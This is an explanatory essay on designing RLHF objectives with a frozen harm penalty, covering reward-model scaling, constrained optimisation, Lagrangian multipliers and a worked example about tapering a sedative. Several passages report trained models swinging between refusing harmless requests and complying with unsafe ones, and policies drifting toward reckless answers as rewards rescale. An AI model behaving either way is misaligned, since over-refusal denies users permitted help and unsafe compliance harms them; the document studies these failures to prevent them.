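# Freezing the Safety Term While Learning the Rest of an Objective

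## The objective, its frozen term and its learned parts

An objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems usually build it from several parts. One part rewards doing the task well, and engineers fit it to data because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Another part penalizes harm. Developers may freeze the harm part while the rest keeps learning, hoping that it will keep having the same effect. Whether it does depends on what they froze, since the parts that still learn can strengthen, weaken or offset its effect.

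### Policies, rewards and reward models

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. A system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The policy determines whether the heater switches on, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. In current AI systems, the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities.

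For a language model the standard setting is simpler in one respect: a request comes in, the model writes a whole answer, and that answer gets a single score. The trouble is where the score comes from. A thermostat has a thermometer, but no instrument measures whether an answer was useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with a reward model, a separate neural network that engineers fit to human comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The fit then relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

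P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Engineers train the network to match these probabilities to people's choices by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the recorded pairs. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward model's zero is therefore arbitrary, which makes it awkward to state how much harm is too much.

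A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score too hard can end up with answers that score well and please nobody. RLHF therefore adds a charge for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

maximise E[r] − η · KL(policy ‖ reference)

E[r] is the average reward over the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have parted: take each answer the policy gives, divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithm of that ratio. A larger η keeps the policy closer to its starting point. (Most texts write this weight as β, a letter that from here on belongs to harm.)

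The drift penalty restrains training, but it is a poor substitute for a safety term because it holds the policy near the reference model even when that model is unsafe. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested its starting model on prompts chosen largely to probe safety, and crowdworkers judged 53% of the answers harmful. A policy held close to that model would have kept giving harmful answers.

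### Charging for harm

A harm cost, c, is a number that measures how harmful an action or answer is, and the harm scorer is whatever computes it. Scorers vary considerably. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studies a tiny simulated world in which an agent can bring water to thirsty people. The scorer is a short table of grades, where a higher grade means less harm: 1 if the person gets relief or comes to no harm, 0.2 if a request passes its deadline, and 0 if anyone receives poisoned water. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a language model grade each answer against yes-or-no propositions, such as whether it contains judgmental language. Dai and colleagues fitted a neural network to comparisons, as one would fit a reward model, but asked crowdworkers which of two answers was more harmful.

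If that network had been trained only on comparisons, the zero point of its cost scale would have been arbitrary. Dai and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe or unsafe. An extra term in the training loss pushes the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones, so a limit on harm can be set relative to zero.

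The simplest way to combine the pieces is to subtract:

J = E[r − β · c]

The penalty weight β is the number of units of reward needed to offset one unit of harm. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sum as the prevailing practice in language-model training, combining separate rewards, including one for safety, with weights that stay fixed throughout.

Picking the weight takes trial and error. *TherapyGym* (2026), a project that trains therapy chatbots, tried penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. Without a penalty, the chatbot still gained therapeutic skill, but its rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. At 0.2 and above, the combined score often fell below zero early in training and the updates became unstable. The project settled on 0.1. That value reflects the scale of its skill scores and its training method at least as much as any view of how bad a violation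 is, so reusing it in another project would be risky.

### A running example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to come off a prescribed sedative quickly, and the chatbot could give two answers. The cautious answer explains why stopping suddenly is dangerous and refers the user to the prescriber. The reckless answer gives a full schedule for stopping within days. The reward model measures only helpfulness and scores the reckless answer higher because it is more complete. The harm scorer penalizes the danger, with a penalty weight β of 4.

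| Answer | Learned reward r | Harm cost c | r − 4c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reckless | 3 | 1 | −1 |

On reward alone, the reckless answer scores 3 and the cautious answer scores 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means people judging only helpfulness would prefer the reckless answer in about 88% of comparisons. With the penalty included, the reckless answer's score falls to −1, below the cautious answer's score of 1.

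Let p be the probability that the policy gives the reckless answer. The average harm cost is then simply p, the average learned reward is 1 + 2p, and the objective is

J(p) = (1 + 2p) − 4p = 1 − 2p

Every reduction in p improves the objective, so training drives p towards zero. The example leaves out the drift penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

### What can be frozen and what can learn

"The safety term is frozen" can mean different things. A designer can freeze the harm scorer, so that the same answer always gets the same harm score; the weight, so that β stays at 4; or the harm limit d, which is the largest average harm score that the training problem allows. Freezing one of these still allows the others to change.

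The OpenAI system shows how easily they come apart. Its total reward is

R_total = R_rm + Σ w_i · φ_i

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, each φ_i is a number from the grader (mostly the probability that some proposition holds), and each w_i is a weight. Mu and colleagues wrote the propositions themselves and tuned the grader's instructions by hand against 518 answers that they had labelled. They then fitted the weights to synthetic answers whose proper ranking they already knew. Somebody who heard that the safety rules in this system were fixed would be right about φ and wrong about w. Safe RLHF splits the term differently: within each round of policy training the cost model and the limit stay put, and the weight moves.

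The reward model is the obvious part of the objective to keep learning, and developers refit it as new comparisons arrive. Dai and colleagues went through three rounds and, from the second round on, added prompts from red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its failures. They also refitted the cost model, which scores harm, in each round, so it was frozen only within a round.

The weights that combine the terms may also be learned. He and colleagues describe fixed weights as standard and propose recomputing them on every batch of answers, giving more weight to whichever reward still varies most relative to its own average. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, shift weight during training towards the objectives with most room to improve. Both groups aimed for better and faster learning across several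 goals. He and colleagues tested their method on tool use and summarising rather than on harm, but their formula would treat a safety score the same way as a formatting score unless the designer added a separate priority weight.

All of these systems also learn a policy. Balogh's design adds another learned part between the policy and the table of harms, which never changes. The agent acts on a learned measure of how acceptable each action is, taking into account what the action leaves possible afterwards. Even a frozen definition of harm may therefore affect the agent's decisions only through a part fitted by training.

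A frozen safety term can lose influence without any plan by the system, though people often describe this failure as the system "routing around" the term. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a full reply ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. A reward model trained on the helpfulness rankings will score the dangerous reply above the refusal, which is correct given its data. If a later refit stretches the reward scale or gives positive credit for the harm itself, the unchanged penalty counts for less. The policy's probabilities then shift through the same arithmetic that taught it to stay on topic, which doesn't require the network to represent the penalty or oppose it.

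### Three ways to attach the term

With a fixed penalty, the designer picks β once and training maximises the reward minus the weighted harm:

maximise E[r] − β · E[c]

With a limit and an adjustable multiplier, the designer picks d, and training raises the weight λ while average harm is above d and lowers it, never past zero, while harm is below:

maximise over policies, minimise over λ ≥ 0: E[r] − λ · (E[c] − d)

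With a hard constraint, the designer removes every harmful option beforehand and training looks for the best of what remains:

maximise E[r] using only answers with c ≤ 0

The multiplier is still a penalty weight. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe it as a learned penalty coefficient, and it differs from β only in how it is set. Researchers have not settled on either. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) presents the multiplier formula as the established approach but proposes returning to a fixed penalty.

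The limit is part of a standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, counted separately from the reward, and sets a limit on each. A policy is feasible if each expected total cost stays within its limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. Altman showed that, with finitely many situations and actions, some best policy follows the same rule at every step, though it may have to choose randomly between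 actions.

A chatbot that answers a single request is the shortest case. The request is the situation, the answer is the only action, and the expected total cost is E[c]. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) includes the drift charge in this problem, so the policy maximises learned reward minus the drift charge while keeping its expected cost under a threshold.

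Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, argues that keeping reward and cost separate lets a designer state what must not happen apart from what is wanted, whereas in a single blended score enough reward can outweigh the prohibition. But a CMDP limits only the expected cost over many runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with an industrial process that must stay below a maximum temperature, which could still overheat in any single run even if the limit on expected cost is met.

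To prevent some harms, a constraint must hold at every step, not just on average. Kushwaha and colleagues mention the torque limits of a robot arm, where a single breach can wreck the hardware. Engineers commonly enforce such constraints from outside the learned policy, with a filter that blocks or replaces a forbidden action before it takes effect.

Language-model developers often want the same strictness but settle for less. Dai and colleagues first wrote their problem with a requirement that every answer to every prompt have a cost of zero or below. They judged this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, since a model can produce an enormous number of answers, so they limited the average cost instead. After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's answers on the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53%. A limit on the average cost permits these remaining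 harmful answers.

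## Fixed penalty weights when the learned reward changes scale

In the sedative example, a penalty weight of 4 is enough because the reckless answer leads by only 2 points of learned reward. Nothing guarantees that the lead stays at 2. Suppose the developers refit the reward model and every score comes out k times larger, in the same order as before. The cautious answer now earns k. The reckless answer earns 3k and still pays a penalty of 4, so it wins when

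3k − 4 > k, that is, when k > 2

At k = 1.5 the cautious answer leads by 1.5 to 0.5. At k = 2 the two answers tie, and at k = 3 the reckless one wins by 5 to 3, although the harm scorer and its weight are exactly as the developers left them. Written in terms of p, the probability of the reckless answer, the objective is

J(p) = k(1 + 2p) − 4p = k + (2k − 4)p

Lowering p improves the objective when k is below 2, but raising it does when k is above 2, so training then pushes p toward 1. Because the best policy jumps from p = 0 to p = 1 at k = 2, a developer who watched only the policy's harm rate might get no warning that k was approaching 2.

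Dividing an objective by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximises it. If we divide this one by k, we get

E[r] − (β/k) · E[c]

Multiplying the learned reward by k therefore has the same effect as leaving the reward alone and dividing the penalty weight β by k. The penalty's influence depends only on this quotient, the effective weight. At k = 4, a written weight of 4 gives an effective weight of 1.

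### The same change with a drift penalty

Putting the drift penalty back into the example makes the change gradual. Let q be the reference model's probability of giving the reckless answer and η, as before, the weight on drift. Setting the derivative of the full objective to zero gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(q / (1 − q)) + (2k − 4) / η

The left side is the log-odds of the reckless answer. Each unit of k adds 2/η to it. With a reference model that gives either answer half the time, and η = 1, the results are:

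| Reward scale k | Cautious score | Reckless score | Best p, no drift charge | Best p, with drift charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | any | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.88 |

A safer reference model delays the failure to a larger k. If the reference model gives the reckless answer only 1% of the time, the trained policy gives it about 7% of the time at k = 3, half the time at a k of about 4.3, and 80% of the time at k = 5.

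The objective now has three terms, and only their sizes relative to each other matter. If rewards double and a developer doubles β to match, this restores the balance between reward and harm but leaves the drift penalty half as strong relative to both. In this example that happens to help, because the policy moves further towards the cautious answer. On other prompts it could just as easily amplify an error in the reward model.

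Because of the drift charge, no finite penalty drives p to zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves this for entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for keeping many actions likely and is equivalent to a drift charge whose reference picks actions uniformly at random. Every action keeps some probability, including the forbidden ones, but a large enough penalty pushes the probability of forbidden actions below any chosen tolerance. A finite penalty can also make the policy's most likely action a safe one. In the sedative example with an even reference model, holding the reckless answer to 1% requires β = 2k + 4.6η. With η = 1, that is 6.6 at the original scale and 10.6 at k = 3.

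Massiani and colleagues tested how a fixed penalty interacts with entropy regularisation in a small grid world where an agent walks past a cliff, losing 1 point per step until it reaches the far side. Larger penalties made the policies safer, but raising the weight on entropy made them less safe, and every fixed penalty eventually failed as that weight grew. The experiment didn't change the reward scale, but it shows that a penalty that is large enough for one set of terms can become too small when a developer increases the weight on another term.

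### What makes the reward scale grow

Ordinary reward-model training can change the reward's scale without anyone intending it, because the Bradley–Terry fit leaves scores unbounded, as Lambert notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that fitting a reward model is logistic regression on score differences. This means that if the model can rank every recorded pair correctly (statisticians call such data separable), no finite set of scores fits best, because scaling up correctly ranked scores always lowers the loss.

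When the preferred answer in a pair leads by g points, the loss for that pair is log(1 + e^(−g)), which is 0.127 for a lead of 2, 0.018 for a lead of 4 and 0.0025 for a lead of 6. *ENCORE* (2025), a method for combining safety reward models, notes in a proof that the loss approaches zero when the prediction is both correct and confident. The loss never reaches zero, so training can always lower it a little by widening the gap.

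Disagreement among raters sets the scale of the learned reward. If 100 people compare the two sedative answers for helpfulness and 88 pick the reckless one, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is almost exactly 2. But datasets often hold only one comparison of a pair. If the rater picked the reckless answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens past 2. A large network trained for many passes over such data can fit nearly all of the comparisons.

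The pull weakens as the gap widens, though. It is 0.12 per comparison at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, so growth slows sharply. Developers also stop training early and regularise. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which trained its reward model for two passes, added a regularisation term of 0.01 times the squared score. For a single pair with a unanimous verdict and scores placed evenly around zero, that term stops the gap at about 3.9, or k = 1.95. This limit is only just short of the flip in this example, and nobody chose it with the harm penalty in mind. The mathematics determines the direction of the drift, but its speed depends on the data, the network and the stopping point, so it has to be measured in each project.

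Refitting on better data can have the same effect. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one in which raters perceive quality with some random noise. The derivation requires fixing the scale of that noise at 1, so when raters become more consistent, the fitted score gaps grow. Suppose clearer instructions raise agreement on the sedative pair from 88% to 98.2%. The fitted gap doubles from 2 to 4 (k = 2), and the penalty now only brings the two answers to a tie, even though the reckless answer is no more helpful than before.

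Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual quality check, would not detect a change in the reward's scale. It depends only on which answer scores higher, so multiplying every score by a positive constant k leaves it unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also checking calibration, meaning whether a predicted 88% comes true 88% of the time. That check would detect scores stretched by overtraining, but not the effect of more consistent raters, because in that case the larger score gaps fit the data correctly.

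Adding reward terms also widens gaps. If a developer adds a reward for thoroughness and the reckless answer leads on that by 2 points as well, its total lead is 4. The balance between terms can be delicate. In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images and text, using weights of 1.0 for safety, 0.3 for an over-refusal penalty, 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.05 for efficiency. In early experiments, when the safety and over-refusal weights were about equal, the model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones.

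The last cause is the length of the task. A chatbot that answers once earns one reward, but an agent that works for many steps can earn reward at each step and be penalized for a harm only once. If a reckless course of action earns 2 extra points per step for T steps and ends in a single harm, the agent gains 2T points and loses 4, so the penalty fails once T exceeds 2. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) derive a sufficient penalty weight whose numerator is the difference between two rewards, each totaled over the whole task, so the weight tends to rise as tasks get longer.

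Delay can also make a fixed penalty too small, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards and penalties by a factor γ per step. Massiani and colleagues find that if the penalty is applied only at the moment of failure, the smallest sufficient penalty grows exponentially with the number of steps an agent can spend in situations where failure is already unavoidable. They suggest applying the penalty earlier, when the agent enters such a situation. Jiang and colleagues instead divide the penalty at step t by γ^t, which cancels the discount.

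### How large a weight is large enough

In the best case, the penalty is exact, which in optimisation theory means that every weight above some finite threshold gives the same solution as the constraint that the penalty replaces. The threshold is the most reward that the policy could gain per unit of harm by breaking the limit, which is 2k in the sedative example.

Whether a penalty is exact depends on its shape. Suppose the developers will tolerate the reckless answer in one case out of ten, so the harm limit d is 0.1. The policy that earns the most reward within that limit has p = 0.1. A linear penalty, the kind used so far, can't deliver it. With any weight above 2k the linear penalty gives p = 0, and with any weight below 2k it gives p = 1. A rectified penalty charges only for harm beyond the limit:

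J(p) = k(1 + 2p) − β · max(p − 0.1, 0)

Up to p = 0.1, the penalty is zero and reckless answers add reward at a rate of 2k. Past p = 0.1, the rate becomes 2k − β. If β exceeds 2k, the rectified objective peaks exactly at the limit, and the average learned reward is 1.2k, compared with 1.0k under the linear penalty.

It offers no extra protection against rescaling. Its threshold is also 2k, and if the reward scale grows too large, the policy still goes to p = 1. The main advantage of a multiplier adjusted during training over a frozen weight is that it would keep rising until it was large enough for k.

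A quadratic penalty, β · max(p − d, 0)², degrades more gradually. The optimum is p = d + k/β, capped at 1. With d = 0.1 and β = 100, the policy gives the reckless answer 11% of the time at k = 1 and 12% at k = 2. However, the policy always exceeds the limit slightly, whatever the weight.

Jiang and colleagues work out a threshold for tasks with many steps. Their method adds the harm so far to what the agent observes, and penalises any run whose total harm passes the limit. They prove that the resulting policy respects the limit on average harm if

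β ≥ (best reward with no constraint − best reward with no run over the limit) / slack

where the slack is the harm limit minus the most average harm that runs within the limit could contribute. Multiplying rewards by k multiplies the numerator by k and leaves the slack alone. For the sedative example with a limit of 0.1, the formula asks for a weight of 20k, although 2k is already enough under their penalty. Guarantees of this type have to cover awkward cases, so they tend to demand far more than a given task needs. Jiang and colleagues did not freeze the weight at such a value in training: they started with a given weight and cut it by 5% at a time, down to a floor, whenever recent runs had stayed within the limit.

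### Certifiable Safe RLHF

The fullest attempt to bring a fixed rectified penalty to language models is *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which replaces two parts of the earlier Safe RLHF system. The first is the harm scorer, which Safe RLHF fitted to both comparisons and labels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the comparisons outweigh the labels, since K answers to a prompt yield K labels but K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and that a safe answer can get an unsafe score just because another answer was safer. It therefore uses a plain classifier, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model whose last six layers the researchers retrained on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1.

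When the researchers trained both kinds of scorer on Safe RLHF's data and tested them on 1,000 held-out answers, the older scorer flagged 422 of the 466 safe answers as unsafe. The classifier flagged only 22 of them, but it missed 8 of the 534 unsafe answers. Because the classifier's output is bounded, harm scores can't drift up or down without limit, but the penalty for harm also can't grow to match a reward model whose scores can keep growing.

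The other change is to the objective. A fixed weight multiplies the amount by which average harm exceeds the limit, and the charge is zero when average harm is within it. The supporting theorem assumes that no reward is larger than R_max in absolute size. It then states that the policy that maximises the objective exceeds the harm limit by at most ε, provided that

β ≥ R_max / ε

To prove this, suppose the best policy exceeded the limit by more than ε. Its reward is at most R_max and its penalty is more than β · ε, which is at least R_max, so its total would be below zero. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so its total would be at least zero, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy was best.

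That last step holds only if the policy within the limit earns a reward of at least zero, but the assumption allows rewards as low as −R_max. Take R_max = 1, ε = 0.1, β = 10 and a harm limit of 0. Suppose a cautious answer has reward −1 and harm 0, and a reckless answer has reward 1 and harm 0.15. The reckless answer scores 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, which beats the cautious answer's −1, yet it exceeds the limit by 0.15 when the theorem allows only 0.1. The constant should be 2R_max/ε or, more precisely, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, divided by ε. Negative rewards are common here because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary.

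The factor of two is easy to repair, but there is a larger gap between the theorem and the training runs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that its algorithm does not use R_max and that in practice it relies on "a fixed moderate λ", where λ is the penalty weight. The paper sets λ to 20 and lists a clip of 50 on scores. If that clip applies to rewards in both directions, they can span 100 points, and a weight of 20 guarantees only that average harm exceeds its limit by no more than 5. Harm scores never go above 1, so this guarantee rules out nothing. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 across that span would require a weight of 1,000.

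The researchers chose a weight of 20 by experiment. When they let the weight vary between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to trick a model into harmful answers) moved into the safe region, but the rest did not. With a fixed weight of 30, every answer was in the safe region, but many scored low on helpfulness. The comparison changes both the size of the weight and whether it varies, so it is weak evidence about the effect of either. It still shows that the useful range of weights was fairly narrow for that reward model.

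The results at a weight of 20 were good. The researchers trained four policies, one for each combination of the two harm scorers and the two objectives. Human reviewers judged what share of the policies' answers was safe, in one test on the project's own prompts and in another on 200 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set.

| Harm scorer | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
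|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and the two together helped by more than the sum of their separate effects. Helpfulness did not decline, and the share of JailbreakBench answers that reviewers found both safe and helpful rose from 47.0% to 85.5%. WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, ranked the four policies in the same order. The JailbreakBench test is less independent than it looks, because the project wrote part of its classifier's training data in the style of that benchmark.

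It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from rectification. The training settings give harm limits of −0.4 and −0.5, which make sense on Safe RLHF's scale, where safe answers score below zero. But the classifier's scores start at 0, so average harm always exceeds a limit of −0.4 and the penalty never switches off. If the printed settings are right, the best-performing policy was trained with an ordinary linear penalty of weight 20. The result would then favour a large frozen weight over that particular multiplier, but provide little evidence about penalising harm only above a limit.

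Most importantly, all four policies used the same kind of reward model at one scale. The experiment shows that a well-chosen fixed weight can work, but it doesn't test what happens if someone refits the reward model and keeps the weight at 20.

### What an oversized weight costs

One way to guard against a growing k is to set the penalty weight much higher than needed. Several experiments measure the drawbacks of doing this.

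*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) starts from a chain of four states in which the agent loses 1 point per step. The agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or its goal in two. Either one ends the episode and stops the losses, so with a mild penalty the best policy is to enter the unsafe state. The longer route is better only if the penalty is more than 2 points. If the agent lost 2 points per step, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

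For larger tasks they propose replacing the reward for entering an unsafe state with a value just below

min(R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C)

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step. D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely, from 1 when actions always work as intended down to 0 when they make no difference. The required penalty therefore grows with the spread of rewards, the length of the task and randomness.

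They also claim that any penalty milder than this value leads to an unsafe policy. The sedative example shows this is too strong. With a single step and rewards between 1 and 3, the formula gives −2, but replacing the reckless answer's reward with 0 is enough to make the cautious answer, which has a reward of 1, the better choice. The formula is more useful as a conservative estimate.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalty size on a grid with a goal, a wall and a patch of lava. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. They varied the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0. Small penalties produced policies that ended up in the lava, while large penalties slowed learning. In a harder task, a simulated robot earned reward continuously for approaching its target, and hitting an obstacle ended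 the episode and took away 1 point. That penalty was too small. Three standard algorithms, including two designed to keep harm at zero, learned to rush for the target and often crashed.

Setting the penalty weight too high did only modest harm in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026). Agents had to visit as wide a variety of situations as possible while keeping a safety cost under a limit, with a quadratic penalty for exceeding it. In a grid world, training took about 2,200 rounds to settle with a penalty weight of 0.005 and about 10,000 with a weight of 100, so a 20,000-fold increase in the weight made training about four and a half times longer. Once the weight was big enough to enforce the limit, raising it further barely changed how widely the agent explored. The same held for weights from 10 to 200 in a task where the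 agent swings up a pole on a moving cart.

This seems to conflict with *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, where raising the weight from 20 to 30 visibly reduced helpfulness, and with *TherapyGym*, where weights of 0.2 and above destabilised training. The shape of the penalty probably explains much of the difference. Wolf and colleagues applied no penalty below the limit, so a huge weight had no effect on a policy that was already safe enough. A penalty on any suspected harm, however slight, continues to affect such a policy, and with an imperfect harm scorer it steers the model away from harmless answers that look risky. A generous margin therefore does little harm only when the penalty is properly rectified and the scorer is accurate.

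Any fixed margin can still be exceeded, and a weight ten times larger than necessary fails once k passes 10. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead have the agent set the penalty from the difference between its current estimates of the highest and lowest long-run rewards. The designer freezes this rule, and the penalty scales automatically with the reward. On the robot task, this cut the crash rate dramatically, though the robot also collected less reward.

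### Bounding the learned reward

The alternative is to keep the penalty fixed and bound the reward. If the reward always lies between 0 and R, the rewards of two answers can differ by at most R, so a penalty larger than R always outweighs the difference. Suppose the developers clip the learned reward in the sedative example to between 0 and 3. However large k becomes, the reckless answer then scores at most 3 − 4 = −1 and the cautious answer scores at least 0, so the ranking no longer flips at k = 2.

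An answer with harm c receives a penalty of βc, so the bound guarantees that it loses to a safe alternative only if its harm exceeds the alternative's by more than R/β. With R = 3 and β = 4, that threshold is 0.75. An answer with a harm score of 0.5 is penalized only 2 points and could still win by being 3 points more helpful. This applies the corrected theorem from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* in reverse, dividing the reward range by the weight to find how much harm the penalty may fail to prevent.

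Clipping also discards information about which answers are better. Suppose a third answer is as safe as the cautious one but more useful, because it explains how doctors usually taper the drug and what to ask them. It has a learned reward of 2 and a harm cost of 0. At k = 1 it beats the cautious answer by 2 to 1. At k = 3 the raw rewards are 6 and 3, the clip turns both into 3, and training no longer favors the better answer. Growth in k, which would have made an unbounded system unsafe, instead makes the bounded system less helpful. Most developers would prefer that failure, but a safety test would not reveal it.

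A smooth bound keeps the ranking but has a similar problem. Passing each reward through the S-shaped function σ squeezes it between 0 and 1. The useful answer's lead over the cautious one is then about 0.15 at k = 1 and 0.05 at k = 3. Any drift penalty stays the same size, so it increasingly outweighs the difference between a good safe answer and a mediocre one. Squeezing the rewards also changes how strict the old safety weight is. With β = 4, the model accepts much less harm when rewards span 1 point than when they span 3, and it is correspondingly more reluctant to give any answer that carries even a slight risk. The developers would need to choose the weight again.

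Cai and colleagues use bounded terms, with safety and over-refusal each scored 0 or 1, helpfulness from 0 to 1, and efficiency from 0 to 1.5 under their settings. With the weights given above, an unsafe answer loses 1 point for safety and can gain at most 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.575 from everything else. Refitting the helpfulness judge can't change that. Weight gaps this wide come close to giving safety strict priority. Compared with an earlier method, their system raised the average safety score on one base model from 76.18 to 82.77 and nearly halved over-refusal, from 38.4 to 19.7. New training data and a mechanism for asking the user clarifying questions also contributed, so these figures don't measure the benefits or drawbacks of the bounds alone.

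Such a guarantee can lapse even when each term is bounded, because their sum can still exceed the penalty. Another term with a weight of 0.5 would let an unsafe answer gain 1.075 elsewhere, slightly more than it loses. An agent that collects a bounded reward at every step can likewise accumulate more than a one-time penalty takes away. Developers have to bound the total reward that competes with the penalty over the whole task, and recheck that bound whenever they add a term or lengthen the task. Dividing each reward by its own spread would also cancel k, but the balance would then change with the answers the policy produces.

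## Multipliers that adjust to hold harm under a limit

When a developer freezes the penalty weight, the amount of harm that results depends on how large the learned rewards become. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead freezes the harm scorer and the limit d, and training adjusts the weight until average harm meets the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this weight, the multiplier λ, as a learned price of violation.

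The problem is the one given earlier:

maximise over policies, minimise over λ ≥ 0: E[r] − λ · (E[c] − d)

Minimising over λ enforces the limit. If a policy's average harm is above d, the bracket is positive and a larger λ can make the total as low as we like, so that policy can never be the solution. If average harm is within the limit, the total is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The solution is therefore the policy with the most reward among those within the limit.

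Training approximates this solution by alternating between the policy and the multiplier. The loop in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, comes down to three steps:

1. Sample a batch of answers from the current policy and score each one for reward and harm.
2. Shift the policy towards answers with a high r − λc, keeping λ still.
3. Move the multiplier in proportion to the excess harm: new λ = max(0, λ + α · (average c − d)).

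The step size α controls how fast λ moves. In the sedative example with a limit of 0.1, the objective is

k(1 + 2p) − λ(p − 0.1)

Each unit of p adds 2k points of reward and subtracts λ points. A multiplier below 2k pushes p towards 1, one above 2k pushes it towards 0, and p can stay at the limit only when λ = 2k. The required multiplier is therefore 2 at the original scale, 4 at k = 2 and 6 at k = 3. A frozen weight of 4 fails once k passes 2, but the update rule keeps raising λ for as long as harm exceeds the limit. Stooke and colleagues state the general result that multiplying all the rewards in a problem by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged and scales the required multiplier by the same constant.

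The drift penalty adds a fixed amount to the required λ. If the reference model gives both outcomes equal probability, holding p at 0.1 requires λ = 2k + 2.2η. At η = 1, this is 4.2 for k = 1 and 6.2 for k = 2.

The rule also lowers λ whenever harm is below the limit, and the policy then takes more risks until harm is back at 0.1. If harmful answers earn more reward, the trained system will be as harmful as the limit allows, so the limit is better read as the expected harm than as a worst case.

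### Harm while the multiplier catches up

The multiplier rises only after harm has exceeded the limit. Suppose training has settled at k = 1 with λ at 4.2, and the developers then install a refitted reward model with scores twice as large. The multiplier needs to be 6.2 but is still 4.2. With α = 0.1, and a policy that adapts fully after every multiplier update, the recovery looks like this:

| Updates since the refit | Multiplier λ | Reckless answers |
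|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 45% |
| 25 | 4.9 | 30% |
| 60 | 5.4 | 20% |
| 110 | 5.7 | 15% |
| 260 | 6.1 | 11% |

Each update adds α times the excess harm to λ, so raising λ by 2 takes a total excess harm of 2/α, or 20 here. This total overshoot equals the harm from 20 batches made up entirely of reckless answers. A larger α reduces it.

While k grows steadily, harm does not return to the limit. When k rises by g per update, the multiplier must rise by 2g per update to match, and it rises that fast only if harm stays 2g/α above the limit. With α = 0.1 and g = 0.005, the policy gives the reckless answer 20% of the time, twice the limit, for as long as k keeps growing at that rate.

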